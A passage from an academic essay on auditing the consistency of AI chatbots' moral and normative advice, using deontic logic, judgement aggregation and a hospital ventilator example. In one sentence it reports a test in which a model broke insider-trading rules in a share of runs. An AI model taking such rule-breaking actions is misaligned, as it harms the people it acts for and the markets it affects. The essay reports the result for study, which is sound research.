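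J1 and J2 pass this test. In a world where every hospital always has enough ventilators, no hospital has to decide who gets the last one. J2 therefore never requires anything, and hospitals can obey J1. Adding J3 makes no difference, because it only classifies an act that nobody in that world has reason to perform. In the actual case, with one ventilator and two patients, the hospital must still break J1 or J2. The six rules of the clinic rota also pass, because a clinic with four shifts could follow them all.

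A criminal defence lawyer may have a duty to keep a client's disclosures secret and a duty to tell the court when the client commits perjury. The lawyer can fulfil both in a world where clients never lie under oath, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. Read literally, the definition is even more lenient. The rules "tell every patient the diagnosis" and "tell no patient the diagnosis" would also count as consistent, because neither is broken in a world without patients.

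The definition does separate two faults that are easy to confuse. "Lock the ward tonight" and "do not lock the ward tonight" conflict in every world where the ward exists, which suggests that whoever wrote them made a mistake. J1 and J2 conflict only when resources run short, and their author may not have thought of shortages.

An auditor who wants to know whether people could follow a system's advice can apply Marcus's idea only to worlds that share the circumstances of the case. The rules then conflict if there is no such world in which all of them are followed. With one ventilator and two patients who need it, J1, J2 and J3 fail this test. The auditor has to decide which facts count as circumstances, and should exclude the agent's own choices. If the auditor held fixed that the hospital gives the ventilator to the older patient, full compliance with J2 would be impossible, and the test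 would treat every breach of a rule as a contradiction between rules.

### Standard deontic logic and its axioms

Standard deontic logic is stricter about J1, J2 and J3 than Marcus's definition. It adds two axioms and one rule to ordinary logic. In the axioms, p → q means "if p, then q" and counts as false only when p is true and q is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as follows, here with O for obligation:

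- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- D, or "no conflicts": O p → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if logic alone proves p, then O p is also provable.

The axioms turn the ventilator contradiction into a five-line proof, where g again stands for giving the younger patient the ventilator and d for giving the older one less care because of his age:

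1. O g (this is J2)
2. O¬d (this is J1, because "not permitted" means "obligatory not to")
3. O(g → d) (from J3)
4. O d (from lines 1 and 3, by K)
5. ¬O¬d (from line 4, by D)

Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. Necessitation yields line 3 only if the auditor adds J3 to the logic as a fixed background truth, because J3 is a classification, not a truth of logic. If J3 described only the actual world, g → d could be true simply because the hospital never does g, and the three judgements would be consistent. An audit that uses this logic must therefore treat its bridge premises as true in every world that matters to the case.

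The axioms can also be read in terms of possible worlds. One world is acceptable from another if everything obligatory in the second happens in the first. An act is obligatory if it happens in all the acceptable worlds and permitted if it happens in at least one. Axiom D requires that there be at least one acceptable world from any world. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (Furbach and Schon, 2014) describes this as there always being a world in which the norms hold. In the ventilator case, J2 allows only worlds with g, J1 excludes every world with d, and J3 excludes every world with g but without d, so no acceptable world remains.

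Removing D gets rid of the contradiction but creates a worse problem, because when no worlds are acceptable, every act happens in "all" of them and is therefore obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* also notes that in every logic that keeps K and necessitation, a single conflict makes every act both obligatory and forbidden.

Agglomeration also follows from K and necessitation, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic lists it as a theorem. That version also distinguishes two principles. The first is that no single duty requires a contradiction, such as both paying and not paying your taxes. The second, D, is that no two duties oppose each other. Someone who follows Williams can accept the first and reject the second. Agglomeration rules out that position, because it combines the opposed duties Op and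 O¬p into the single impossible duty O(p ∧ ¬p).

A logic that tolerates conflicts must therefore weaken other principles besides D. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic* (Goble 2003) ranks possible worlds by value without assuming that any is best. If any two worlds are comparable and the ranking meets some other conditions, the result is standard deontic logic. Without these conditions, the result is a weaker logic, P, in which obligations can conflict. An auditor who thinks some values are incomparable has a reason to prefer P, though P yields fewer consequences from the same answers.

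### Duties after a duty has failed

Standard deontic logic can also find a contradiction where most people see none. Roderick Chisholm discovered the best-known case in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* gives his four sentences in roughly this form:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
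3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies to someone who breaks another duty. The four sentences seem to describe an ordinary lapse, and none seems to follow from the others. Let h stand for helping and t for telling. The most natural translation is O h, O(h → t), ¬h → O¬t and ¬h. The first two give O t by K, and the last two give O¬t. Axiom D rules out both holding together, so the set is inconsistent.

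Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, checked a version about stealing with Hyper, a program that searches for proofs. They translated the sentences into a description logic, a formal language for classes of things and the relations between them, and then into the clauses that Hyper accepts. Hyper tries to build a situation in which all the clauses hold. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the set is inconsistent. They compared three translations, with s for "a steals" and p for "a is punished":

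| Sentence | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ought not to steal | O¬s | O¬s | O¬s |
| a steals | s | s | s |
| If a steals, a ought to be punished | s → O p | O(s → p) | s → O p |
| If a does not steal, a ought not to be punished | O(¬s → ¬p) | O(¬s → ¬p) | ¬s → O¬p |
| Result | Inconsistent | Consistent, but the third sentence is redundant | Consistent, but the fourth sentence is redundant |

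To test whether a sentence is redundant, Furbach and colleagues replaced it with its negation and ran the program again. If the new set is inconsistent, the original sentence follows from the others. Redundancy here shows that the translation has lost the sentence's meaning. In version 2, the duty not to steal implies O(s → p) whatever p stands for, so it would equally imply that thieves ought to receive a reward. In version 3, the fourth sentence is true only because a steals. They still consider version 3 the most careful of the three, because both of its conditional norms put the obligation after the if-clause.

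According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejecting axiom D does not solve the puzzle, because Jones would still have a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to, and nothing in the story suggests that he faces a dilemma. Another version raises a further problem. You promise to meet a friend, fail to turn up, and ought to apologise, and the logic yields a duty both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) avoid these results by distinguishing what ought ideally to happen from what actually ought to happen once certain facts are settled. Ideally, you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but once you have decided to break it, you actually ought to apologise. Critics object that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two should guide action.

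*On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) draws the simpler lesson that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from where we are, which may not be a perfect one. This supports judging norms within the circumstances of the case. The first three sentences about Jones pass that test, since he could go and tell his neighbours that he is coming. He breaks a rule by not going, but the rules are still compatible.

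Advice of this form is common, because people often ask for help after they have done something wrong. A chatbot may tell a tenant to pay the rent on time, not to warn the landlord if the payment will be on time, and to warn the landlord if it will be late. If the tenant then says that the payment will be late, an audit program that uses the first translation will report a contradiction, even though the advice is sensible.

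### What each account counts as a conflict

Marcus's definition misses the conflict over the ventilator, and standard deontic logic can report a conflict in Chisholm's set. For advice on particular cases, Marcus's test gives a more sensible result in both when the circumstances are held fixed. This version also flags real moral dilemmas, and whether a system may leave such a conflict unresolved is a separate question. The table applies each account to J1, J2 and J3 in the ventilator case and to Chisholm's set. Because the results differ, an audit that reports a number of contradictions must state which account it used.

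| Account | What counts as a contradiction | J1, J2 and J3 | Chisholm's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only | A norm together with its own denial, such as O p and ¬O p | No | No |
| Agglomeration with "ought implies can" | Duties that nobody could fulfil together | Yes | Yes, in version 1 |
| Williams: no agglomeration | A single duty that nobody could fulfil, or a norm and its denial | No, if the account also drops D or the transfer principle | No |
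| Prima facie duties | Final duties that nobody could fulfil together | Only if J1 and J2 are both final | Only if all its duties are final |
| Marcus | Rules that nobody could obey together in any possible world | No | No |
| Marcus, with the circumstances held fixed | Rules that nobody could obey together in the case at hand | Yes | No |
| Standard deontic logic | Norms that leave no acceptable world | Yes, if J3 holds in every acceptable world | Yes in version 1, no in versions 2 and 3 |

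## Which answers belong to one set

The model gave the ventilator answers J1, J2 and J3 to three strangers in separate conversations. Calling the answers a contradiction assumes that they belong together, as a doctor's statements on Monday and Tuesday do. A language model's answers may not belong together, for several reasons. The model picks each answer at random from a range of likely ones, so it may answer the same question "yes" once and "no" the next time. It plays roles when users ask it to, and it follows the instructions of operators (the businesses that build services on it), two of which may want opposite policies. Its developer also replaces it with new versions, sometimes within months.

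A commitment is a normative judgement that an auditor can attribute to the system, not just to one sampled answer. To test commitments together, the auditor has to decide what counts as the system and which answers are good evidence of its commitments.

### One conversation, one deployment or one set of weights

In a related debate about minds, philosophers disagree about which individual a user talks to. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates, including the hardware that runs the model and the model as it runs on a single conversation. Because some services switch models mid-conversation, David Chalmers proposed another candidate, the thread, in which each model takes over the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* defends the single-conversation view even when the model changes. Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates because he thinks there is too little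 psychological connection between one run of the network and the next.

An auditor can decide which answers belong to one set without settling where the AI system's mind is, by finding out who relies on the answers together and who could correct a conflict between them.

The smallest useful set is the answers from a single conversation. If a chatbot gives one hospital manager J1, J2 and J3 in an afternoon, the manager cannot act on all of the advice. This is the clearest case of a system contradicting itself, because the earlier answers were in the model's context when it produced the later ones. The auditor should leave out answers that the chatbot has withdrawn and the notes that some models write while they work towards an answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers let a model reason for a while, started separate continuations from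 that point and compared the beliefs that each expressed. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during deliberation, so an early judgement may not be the model's final one.

A deployment is one version of a model together with the operator's instructions, the tools it can use and the sampling settings. Libert and colleagues evaluate agents at this level because a model's behaviour can change greatly with its settings. In a test about insider trading, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3 per cent at temperature 0.6 (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random). GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused at every temperature. If answers within a deployment contradict each other, users of one service have received advice that nobody could follow as a whole. This can happen without a fault in any single conversation, since each may be consistent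 on its own. The operator can often correct such a conflict by changing the instructions.

The widest unit is one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a version of a model) under all possible prompts. A contradiction at this level shows very little, because the model may only be following different instructions. If one hospital instructs it to ignore age and another to maximise life-years, it will give J1 at the first and J2 at the second. An auditor can learn more at this level by asking plain questions without roles or operator instructions. If those answers conflict, so do the model's defaults, which apply wherever operators don't override them.

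The audit should treat answers from different versions separately. If J1 came from a version that the developer has since replaced and J2 came from its successor, a conflict between them doesn't mean that either version contradicts itself, and the developer may have corrected a mistake. But a hospital that copied J1 into its procedures still has a conflict between those procedures and the new answer. The audit should therefore record which version gave each answer.

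Asking the model which answers are its own does not help much. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines five conceptions of what a model's "I" refers to, including the weights, a single instance and the whole model family. It also tests whether changing what a model says about itself changes its behaviour. If developers can train a model to describe itself in any of these ways, its description is weak evidence about which earlier answers it should stand by.

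### Assumptions, refusals and hedges

A chatbot might answer J2 when asked what a utilitarian would do with the last ventilator (utilitarians judge acts by how much well-being they produce). It has then said what follows from utilitarianism without endorsing it. The auditor should record the answer as "if utilitarianism is right, then J2", or u → J2, where u is the claim that utilitarianism is right. This can conflict with J1 and J3 only if the system also accepts u. The auditor should also check that the answer keeps the assumption to the end. A reply that starts with "a utilitarian would say" and finishes with "so give it to the younger patient" contains an unconditional verdict.

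Refusals leave gaps in the set. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) distinguishes not accepting a statement from accepting its negation. A chatbot that declines to say whether J2 is right has accepted neither that it is right nor that it is wrong, so its refusal cannot contradict anything. A chatbot can therefore be perfectly consistent by refusing every question, so an audit should report the share of questions answered alongside the number of contradictions. Refusals by agents are different because doing nothing has consequences. In the chemical leak test, Libert and colleagues treat consistently waiting for a human as a verdict, just like consistently intervening.

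A hedged answer such as "J2 in most cases" should go into the set with its qualification. If the system gives probabilities, the auditor can check those too, assuming that norms can be true or false. At most two of J1, J2 and J3 can be true in the ventilator case, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Probabilities of 60 per cent each are coherent because they total 1.8, but 70 per cent each would be incoherent because the total would be 2.1.

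### How far the format moves a verdict

Even a direct, unqualified answer may depend more on the question's layout than on its content. Oh and Demberg (2025) studied this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Takemoto had earlier concluded that most of the models tested shared some human preferences, such as saving humans over pets.

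Oh and Demberg found a flaw in how that study generated its dilemmas. When the groups differed in size, the option labelled "Case 1" saved the larger group about three-quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives.

They generated 50,000 new dilemmas with the features balanced between the two options and gave them to four models in 16 formats. The formats combined eight templates with two pairs of labels, "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Some templates swapped the labels or the order of the options, and others changed the punctuation or turned the instruction into a question, but none changed the content of the dilemmas. The table shows how often the models' answers differed from those in the original format, averaged over the templates, and how often all 16 answers agreed.

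| Model | Answers changed, "Case" labels | Answers changed, "(A)/(B)" labels | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

Random guessing would produce 16 identical answers only about 0.003 per cent of the time, so the largest model had some stable preferences. Its most stable preferences were for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. The models did well in all the formats when one option killed people and the other spared them, so their inconsistent answers in the dilemmas probably did not come from misunderstanding the task.

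The figures are limited evidence about commitments. Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with the same prompt. They also discarded refusals, although they considered "I cannot choose" a good response in principle.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to wording. Libert and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For eight of them, including those two, paraphrasing changed the rate of an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. They ran each wording 100 times, so random sampling explains little of this difference. A single answer to one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model has a commitment.

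### When consistent samples have an inconsistent majority

One remedy is to ask each question many times and combine the answers. In *Incoherent Values?*, for example, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked models to choose between the same two statements 20 times, ten in each order, and combined the choices into one win rate. This reduces the effect of option order on a single comparison, but when several questions are linked, taking the majority answer to each can create a contradiction that none of the samples contained.

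Suppose an auditor puts all three ventilator judgements to a chatbot in three separate runs:

| | J1 | J2 | J3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Sample B | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Sample C | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Majority | accepts, 2 to 1 | accepts, 2 to 1 | accepts, 2 to 1 |

Each sample is consistent, but most samples accept each of the three judgements, taken separately, and the three together are inconsistent. An auditor who looked only at the majority answers would report a contradiction that the chatbot did not produce in any run.

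This is the discursive dilemma, which philosophers and legal scholars first studied in groups of people. In a standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. One judge finds both, another finds only a contract, and the third finds only a breach. The court then has a majority for each requirement but a majority against liability. According to *Paradoxes*, a web page on judgement aggregation, majorities can be inconsistent in this way whenever the statements and their negations include a minimal inconsistent set of three or more. J1, J2 and J3 form such a set.

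List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the judgements of two or more individuals into one collective set. Each individual's set must be complete (it contains every statement on the list or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (it contains every statement on the list that follows from it). They impose three conditions on the procedure:

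- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of such individual sets.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if individuals swap their sets.
- Systematicity: the collective judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

If the list includes two independent statements, the statement that both are true, and the negation of that statement, no procedure that meets these conditions always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed result.

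The three samples also illustrate the proof if the auditor adds J1 ∧ J2 and its negation to the list. Only sample A accepts J1 ∧ J2. J1, J2 and ¬(J1 ∧ J2) therefore have two supporters each, so by anonymity and systematicity the procedure must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept J1 ∧ J2, which implies J1, even though it has not accepted J1. The general proof extends this pattern to any odd number of individuals. With an even number, J1 ∧ J2 and its negation can have equal support, and the procedure must then accept both or neither.

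An auditor who wants one combined set therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements:

- Letting one sample decide, such as the answer at temperature 0, gives up anonymity. The result is as consistent as that sample, but it ignores all the others.
- Voting on two judgements and deriving the third gives up systematicity. In the example, this rejects whichever judgement the auditor leaves until last, so the auditor's choice determines the result.
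- Requiring more than a simple majority gives up completeness, because some statements and their negations will both fall short.
- Limiting the procedure to samples that can be placed on a line gives up universal domain. For every statement, the samples that accept it must all be on one side of those that reject it. With an odd number of samples, the majority then agrees with the middle sample on everything. This is impossible for A, B and C, because each is the only one to reject some judgement and would have to be at an end of the line.

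A higher threshold is probably the most useful option for an audit, because it treats all samples alike and leaves disputed points open. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, presents a result by Dietrich and List that gives the threshold. If the largest minimal inconsistent set has k members, accepting only statements that more than (k−1)/k of the individuals accept guarantees consistency. For J1, J2 and J3, k is 3, so the threshold is more than two-thirds, or at least 21 out of 30 samples. If all three judgements passed, the samples would accept more than two of them on average, so at least one sample would accept all three, which is inconsistent.

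The more judgements a conflict involves, the higher the threshold must be. For the six rules of the clinic rota, more than five-sixths of the samples must agree, which means at least 26 out of 30. For the 100 judgements about compassionate leave, more than 99 per cent must agree, so in any audit with 100 samples or fewer, all the samples would have to agree.

The auditor can also skip the vote and check each sample separately, as long as every sample answers all the linked questions. Answers from separate conversations do not show whether the chatbot would contradict itself within a single run. Suppose users asked about J1, J2 and J3 in different conversations, and the chatbot accepted each two-thirds of the time. If its answers vary together as in the table, no run that covered all three questions would contain the contradiction, but if they vary independently, about 30 per cent of such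 runs would accept all three (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27).

If the acceptance rates are high enough, some runs must contain the contradiction. Suppose the chatbot accepts each of the three judgements 80 per cent of the time, and asking the questions together does not change this. It then accepts 2.4 judgements per run on average. A run without the contradiction accepts at most two, so at least 40 per cent of the runs must contain it.

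### Majority labels in benchmarks

Majority voting by human raters can create the same problem in a benchmark's reference answers. Suppose nine people label J1, J2 and J3 as right or wrong, and three of them agree with sample A, three with B and three with C. Each judgement then gets six votes out of nine, so the benchmark labels all three as right. A model with consistent answers can match at most two of these labels, so a model has to be inconsistent to get a perfect score on these items.

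Majority labels can support a conclusion that no rater accepts. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that this is worthwhile if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has the support of two employees. A model that matched the majority labels on the conditions and reasoned correctly from them would recommend a sacrifice that everyone opposes.

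The ETHICS dataset leaves out items on which raters disagreed, which has a similar effect to raising the threshold. But the guarantee of consistency holds only if the same people label all the linked items. If separate groups label J1, J2 and J3, each label could be unanimous and the set could still be inconsistent. Finding out how often published benchmarks contain such sets would require checking their labels jointly.

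### Does a model have one set of values?

Some researchers doubt that a language model has commitments at all. One such view, which Ajayi and colleagues trace to 2023 work by Shanahan and others, is that a model is a superposition of a vast number of possible characters, with no single stable identity. The model has learned to continue text by many kinds of speaker, and each prompt makes some characters more likely than others. Samples A, B and C would then come from three characters who disagree, and an auditor would be wrong to say that the model contradicts itself, just as a reader would be wrong to say that a novelist contradicts herself because her characters argue.

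Libert and colleagues point out that a system with the power to decide always expresses some policy through its behaviour, because whatever it does leads to some outcome. An agent at the chemical site either enters the code or leaves the leak to spread, whichever character is speaking. There is also evidence that the characters are more than surface role-play. Ajayi and colleagues cite research that found stable internal representations of personas, connected across different aspects of a model's behaviour. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that a Google search did not find many of the striking phrases in a model's conversations, so if the words are not the model's own, it is unclear whose they are.

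The argument from behaviour does not prove enough to support an audit of commitments. A policy in this minimal sense only assigns probabilities to verdicts in each situation, and "this system accepts J1 in two-thirds of runs" does not contradict "it accepts J2 in two-thirds of runs". Libert and colleagues themselves distinguish a policy from a coherent policy, and they leave open whether a model has an underlying policy that surface wording obscures or only responses that vary with wording.

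The objection applies most strongly to treating all outputs of a set of weights as one body of belief. It applies much less to an audit of a deployment, where the operator has chosen one character to present to everyone under one name. A hospital could not excuse conflicting advice by saying that different characters gave it. The auditor can report that the service gave incompatible advice without claiming that the model has incompatible values. To attribute a commitment, the auditor needs stronger evidence. The system should give the judgement without a borrowed assumption, and repeat it across samples and rewordings often enough to pass the threshold for the linked set.

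## Closure: what the given answers commit a system to

The closure of a set of judgements is the set together with everything that follows from it under stated rules of inference. It matters because people act on a system's answers and on what follows from them. If a system tells a tenant that landlords must return every deposit within 14 days and that her payment was a deposit, she can conclude that her landlord must return it within 14 days, even though the system never said so. A contradiction can also be easier to see in the closure than in the answers themselves.

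### The consequence operation

Logicians describe "everything that follows" with a consequence operation, written Cn. It takes a set of statements A and returns Cn(A), the set of all statements that A entails. A standard consequence operation has three properties, where A ⊆ B means that every member of A is also in B:

- Inclusion: A ⊆ Cn(A). The closure contains the original statements.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Adding statements never removes a conclusion.
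- Idempotence: Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A). Closing a set that is already closed adds nothing.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, use a closure of this kind to define when an AI system may rely on a message. The closure starts with the given facts and repeatedly adds every conclusion whose premises are already present, until nothing new appears. Suppose a chatbot says that a clinic must treat Ann before Ben, Ben before Carla and Carla before Dev, and the only rule is that if one patient comes before a second, and the second before a third, then the first comes before the third. The first round adds Ann before Carla and Ben before Dev. The second adds Ann before Dev, which completes the closure with six judgements, three of which the chatbot never stated.

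### From a three-way conflict to one question

In the ventilator case, J2 gives the last ventilator to the patient with more years to gain, and J3 classifies this as giving the older patient less care because of age. Together they entail a further judgement:

- J4: The older patient ought to get less care because of his age.

In symbols this is O d, a line in the earlier proof that the three judgements conflict. The chatbot never said this, and since it also gave J1, it would probably deny J4 if asked.

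The auditor can therefore ask: "One patient is 40 and the other is 80, and there is one ventilator. Ought the older patient to get less care because of his age?" If the chatbot says yes, its answer contradicts J1, and this is clear without considering J3. If it says no, it has rejected a consequence of J2 and J3 and has to withdraw one of them. The chatbot might also explain that the older patient gets less care because he has fewer years to gain, not because of his age. That amounts to rejecting J3, and it shows how the system would resolve the conflict. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the original conflict remains.

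The same method works for larger conflicts. In a minimal inconsistent set with k members, any k − 1 of them entail that the remaining one is false. Any five of the six rules for the clinic rota entail that the last two nurses must share a shift, so the auditor can ask about those two nurses alone. In the compassionate leave example, 99 comparisons determine the hundredth. The main use of closure in an audit is to replace a conflict spread over many answers with one question that a person can understand.

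The reply to that question is a new sample and needs the same care as the others. The phrase "because of his age" sounds like an accusation, so a model might answer "no" because of the wording. The auditor should rephrase the question and ask it several times, both in new conversations, to test whether the system accepts J4 by default, and after the earlier answers, to test whether it detects the conflict.

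### Rules of inference for norms

Ordinary logic can give the wrong result if we encode a norm as a statement of fact. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the example of a duty not to kill. If we encode this duty as "nobody kills", a single killing contradicts it, even though the duty still applies after someone breaks it.

Input/output logic, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in *Input/Output Logics* (2000), avoids this by keeping norms apart from facts. It writes a norm as a pair (a, x), which means "in situation a, x ought to be the case". In *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007), logic acts only as a "secretarial assistant" to the norms: it prepares the facts that go in and unpacks the obligations that come out. Five rules allow new pairs to follow from old ones:

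- Strengthening the input (SI): from (a, x) to (b, x), if b entails a. A duty that applies to every customer applies to every customer in Leeds.
- Weakening the output (WO): from (a, x) to (a, y), if x entails y. A duty to phone and write is also a duty to phone.
- Conjunction (AND): from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y).
- Disjunction of inputs (OR): from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x). If x is due in either situation, it is due even when nobody knows which of the two has arisen.
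- Cumulative transitivity (CT): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y). What ought to happen can serve as an input for further duties.

Makinson and van der Torre combine these rules into four basic output operations. The simplest is out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))), where N is the set of norms, A is the set of facts, and Cn gives everything that follows from a set by ordinary logic. This operation derives all the consequences of the facts, collects the obligations of every norm whose situation is among those consequences, and then derives all the consequences of those obligations.

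| Operation | Name | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ | Simple-minded | SI, WO, AND |
| out₂ | Basic | SI, WO, AND, OR |
| out₃ | Reusable | SI, WO, AND, CT |
| out₄ | Basic reusable | all five |

An example adapted from Steen shows how the four differ. A chatbot gives a shop three pieces of advice: if an item is faulty, the shop should offer a refund; if an item arrived late, the shop should offer a voucher; and if the shop ought to answer a complaint with a refund or a voucher, it should make the offer in writing. As pairs, these are (f, r), (l, v) and (r ∨ v, w). The last pair means that once a refund or voucher is on offer, the shop ought to write to the customer.

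| What the shop knows | out₁ | out₂ | out₃ | out₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item was faulty and late | r, v | r, v | r, v, w | r, v, w |
| The item was faulty or late, but not which | nothing | r ∨ v | nothing | r ∨ v, w |

The table omits trivial truths and the consequences of the obligations it lists. In the second row, WO turns the first two norms into (f, r ∨ v) and (l, r ∨ v), and OR combines them into (f ∨ l, r ∨ v). Only CT can then use that obligation to derive w. This last step is open to doubt because it assumes the shop will do what it ought to do. A shop that offers neither a refund nor a voucher has nothing to put in writing. Makinson and van der Torre call OR and CT "questionable", so an auditor should say which rules a derived judgement depends on.

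The ventilator conflict can be derived using only the three rules of out₁. Let c be the situation with one ventilator and two patients, and treat J3 as the background truth that g entails d. J2 is (c, g), so WO gives (c, d), which is J4. J1 applies in every situation, so SI narrows it to (c, ¬d). De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues (2024), in *Obligations and permissions, algebraically*, call a set of norms internally incoherent if it demands incompatible things in the same possible situation. The closure of J1 and J2 meets this definition because it contains both (c, d) and (c, ¬d). J1 and J2 as stated do not, because J1 applies everywhere and J2 only in a shortage.

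SI can also produce conflicts from sensible rules, because it ignores exceptions. Makinson and van der Torre give the example of a cottage subject to two norms. It should have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If the cottage has a dog, the second norm requires a fence, but WO and SI also turn the first norm into a duty to have no fence. Makinson and van der Torre consider dropping SI altogether too drastic, since most general rules do apply to particular cases. Constrained input/output logic instead cuts back the set of norms until the output is consistent.

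### Ross's paradox

WO has a stranger result, which the Danish philosopher Alf Ross described in 1941. Posting a letter entails posting it or burning it, so under WO "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it". Nobody who said the first would accept the second, which sounds like an offer of a choice. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) gives another version, in which an obligation to pay tax implies an obligation to pay tax or rob a bank.

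A defender of WO can reply that the new duty to post or burn the letter offers no choice between the two. Burning it would fulfil that duty but break the original duty to post it, which remains in force. On this view, the derived sentence is true but misleading, because it leaves out that the letter must be posted. Critics answer that a duty should specify what would count as doing the right thing, and burning the letter wouldn't.

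An auditor can't solve this by dropping WO, because J4 depends on it. A narrower remedy is to keep WO but not ask "must you do p or q?" when the closure already contains a duty to do p or a duty to do q. This removes the question about burning the letter but keeps the one about offering a refund or a voucher, because the shop that doesn't know what went wrong has neither duty separately.

Language models do not reliably follow either standard deontic logic or everyday intuition here. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 640 short deontic inferences. The models tended to accept Ross's step, such as the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". The researchers marked this step as invalid, in line with intuition, but it is valid in standard deontic logic,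 so accepting it is a mistake only by the intuitive standard.

Less excusably, most of the models did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", although they tended to accept the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Wording explains part of this. GPT-4o refused to infer that people "can choose to" look after their health from the premise that they must, because it read the phrase as meaning "optional". GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 84 to 97 per cent when the prompt included one worked example of each pattern. These models are two or more generations old, but the finding matters for any audit in which a language model works out the consequences. The model may use rules that the auditor did not choose, or apply them to one phrasing and not another.

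### The consequences that nobody can list

The best-known objection to closure is that no finite reasoner knows everything that follows from what it accepts. Philosophers call the assumption that a reasoner does know all this "logical omniscience". Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic without knowing every theorem, and it seems unfair to say she believes whatever a mathematician later derives from them.

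Norms have the same problem. Steen notes that even a small set of norms has infinite output, because the output includes endless variations on trivial truths. Checking whether it contains a given obligation is coNP-complete for each of the four operations. Roughly, this means that the time every known method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Part of the answer is that closure need not describe what a system believes. The answers commit the chatbot to J4 in the sense that it must accept J4 or withdraw J2 or J3. This can be true even if the chatbot has never considered J4 or rejects it when asked. Similarly, someone's budget can commit her to selling her car before she realises it.

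An auditor can work from a finite list of obligations instead of the whole infinite set. Steen's program rio computes such a list, from which all the other obligations follow, by turning the task into a series of satisfiability problems. He distinguishes this from testing obligations one at a time, where the tester has to guess which ones might be in force and may miss an important one. An auditor limited to single tests would have to guess at consequences like J4, because nobody has asked about them yet.

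A weaker standard holds the system only to what follows by short or obvious steps. In the procedure Alglave and Cousot describe, this means stopping after one or two rounds. It seems fair to expect a chatbot to infer J4 from J2 and J3, which takes one application of WO.

The limit is somewhat arbitrary, though. A two-round closure is not idempotent, because closing its result again adds new conclusions. If a system accepts each new conclusion when asked, the auditor can use it as a premise and eventually reach conclusions that were never obvious. Each step in the compassionate leave example is trivial, but the last comparison depends on 99 others. A reasonable policy is to report the number of steps with each finding and treat failures on long chains as less serious, although an employer who has to follow the advice still faces the conflict even if it takes 99 steps to derive.

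### When the answers already conflict

The other main objection concerns inconsistent sets. In classical logic, a statement and its negation together entail every statement, which is called explosion. The proof goes from p to "p or q", where q is any statement, and then from "p or q" and "not p" to q. Two conflicting duties led to arbitrary duties in the same way earlier. The first step also produces Ross's paradox.

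The classical closure of J1, J2 and J3 therefore contains every statement, so the auditor cannot use it to work out what the system is committed to. Real systems give so many answers that any large audit would probably run into this problem immediately.

Steen notes that unconstrained input/output logic cannot handle conflicting norms without producing arbitrary conclusions, but it does confine those conclusions to situations where the norms conflict. In the ventilator case, AND combines (c, d) and (c, ¬d) into a duty to do the impossible, and WO then derives any duty at all. This happens only in situation c. When there are enough ventilators, J2 does not apply, and the output contains only J1 and its consequences.

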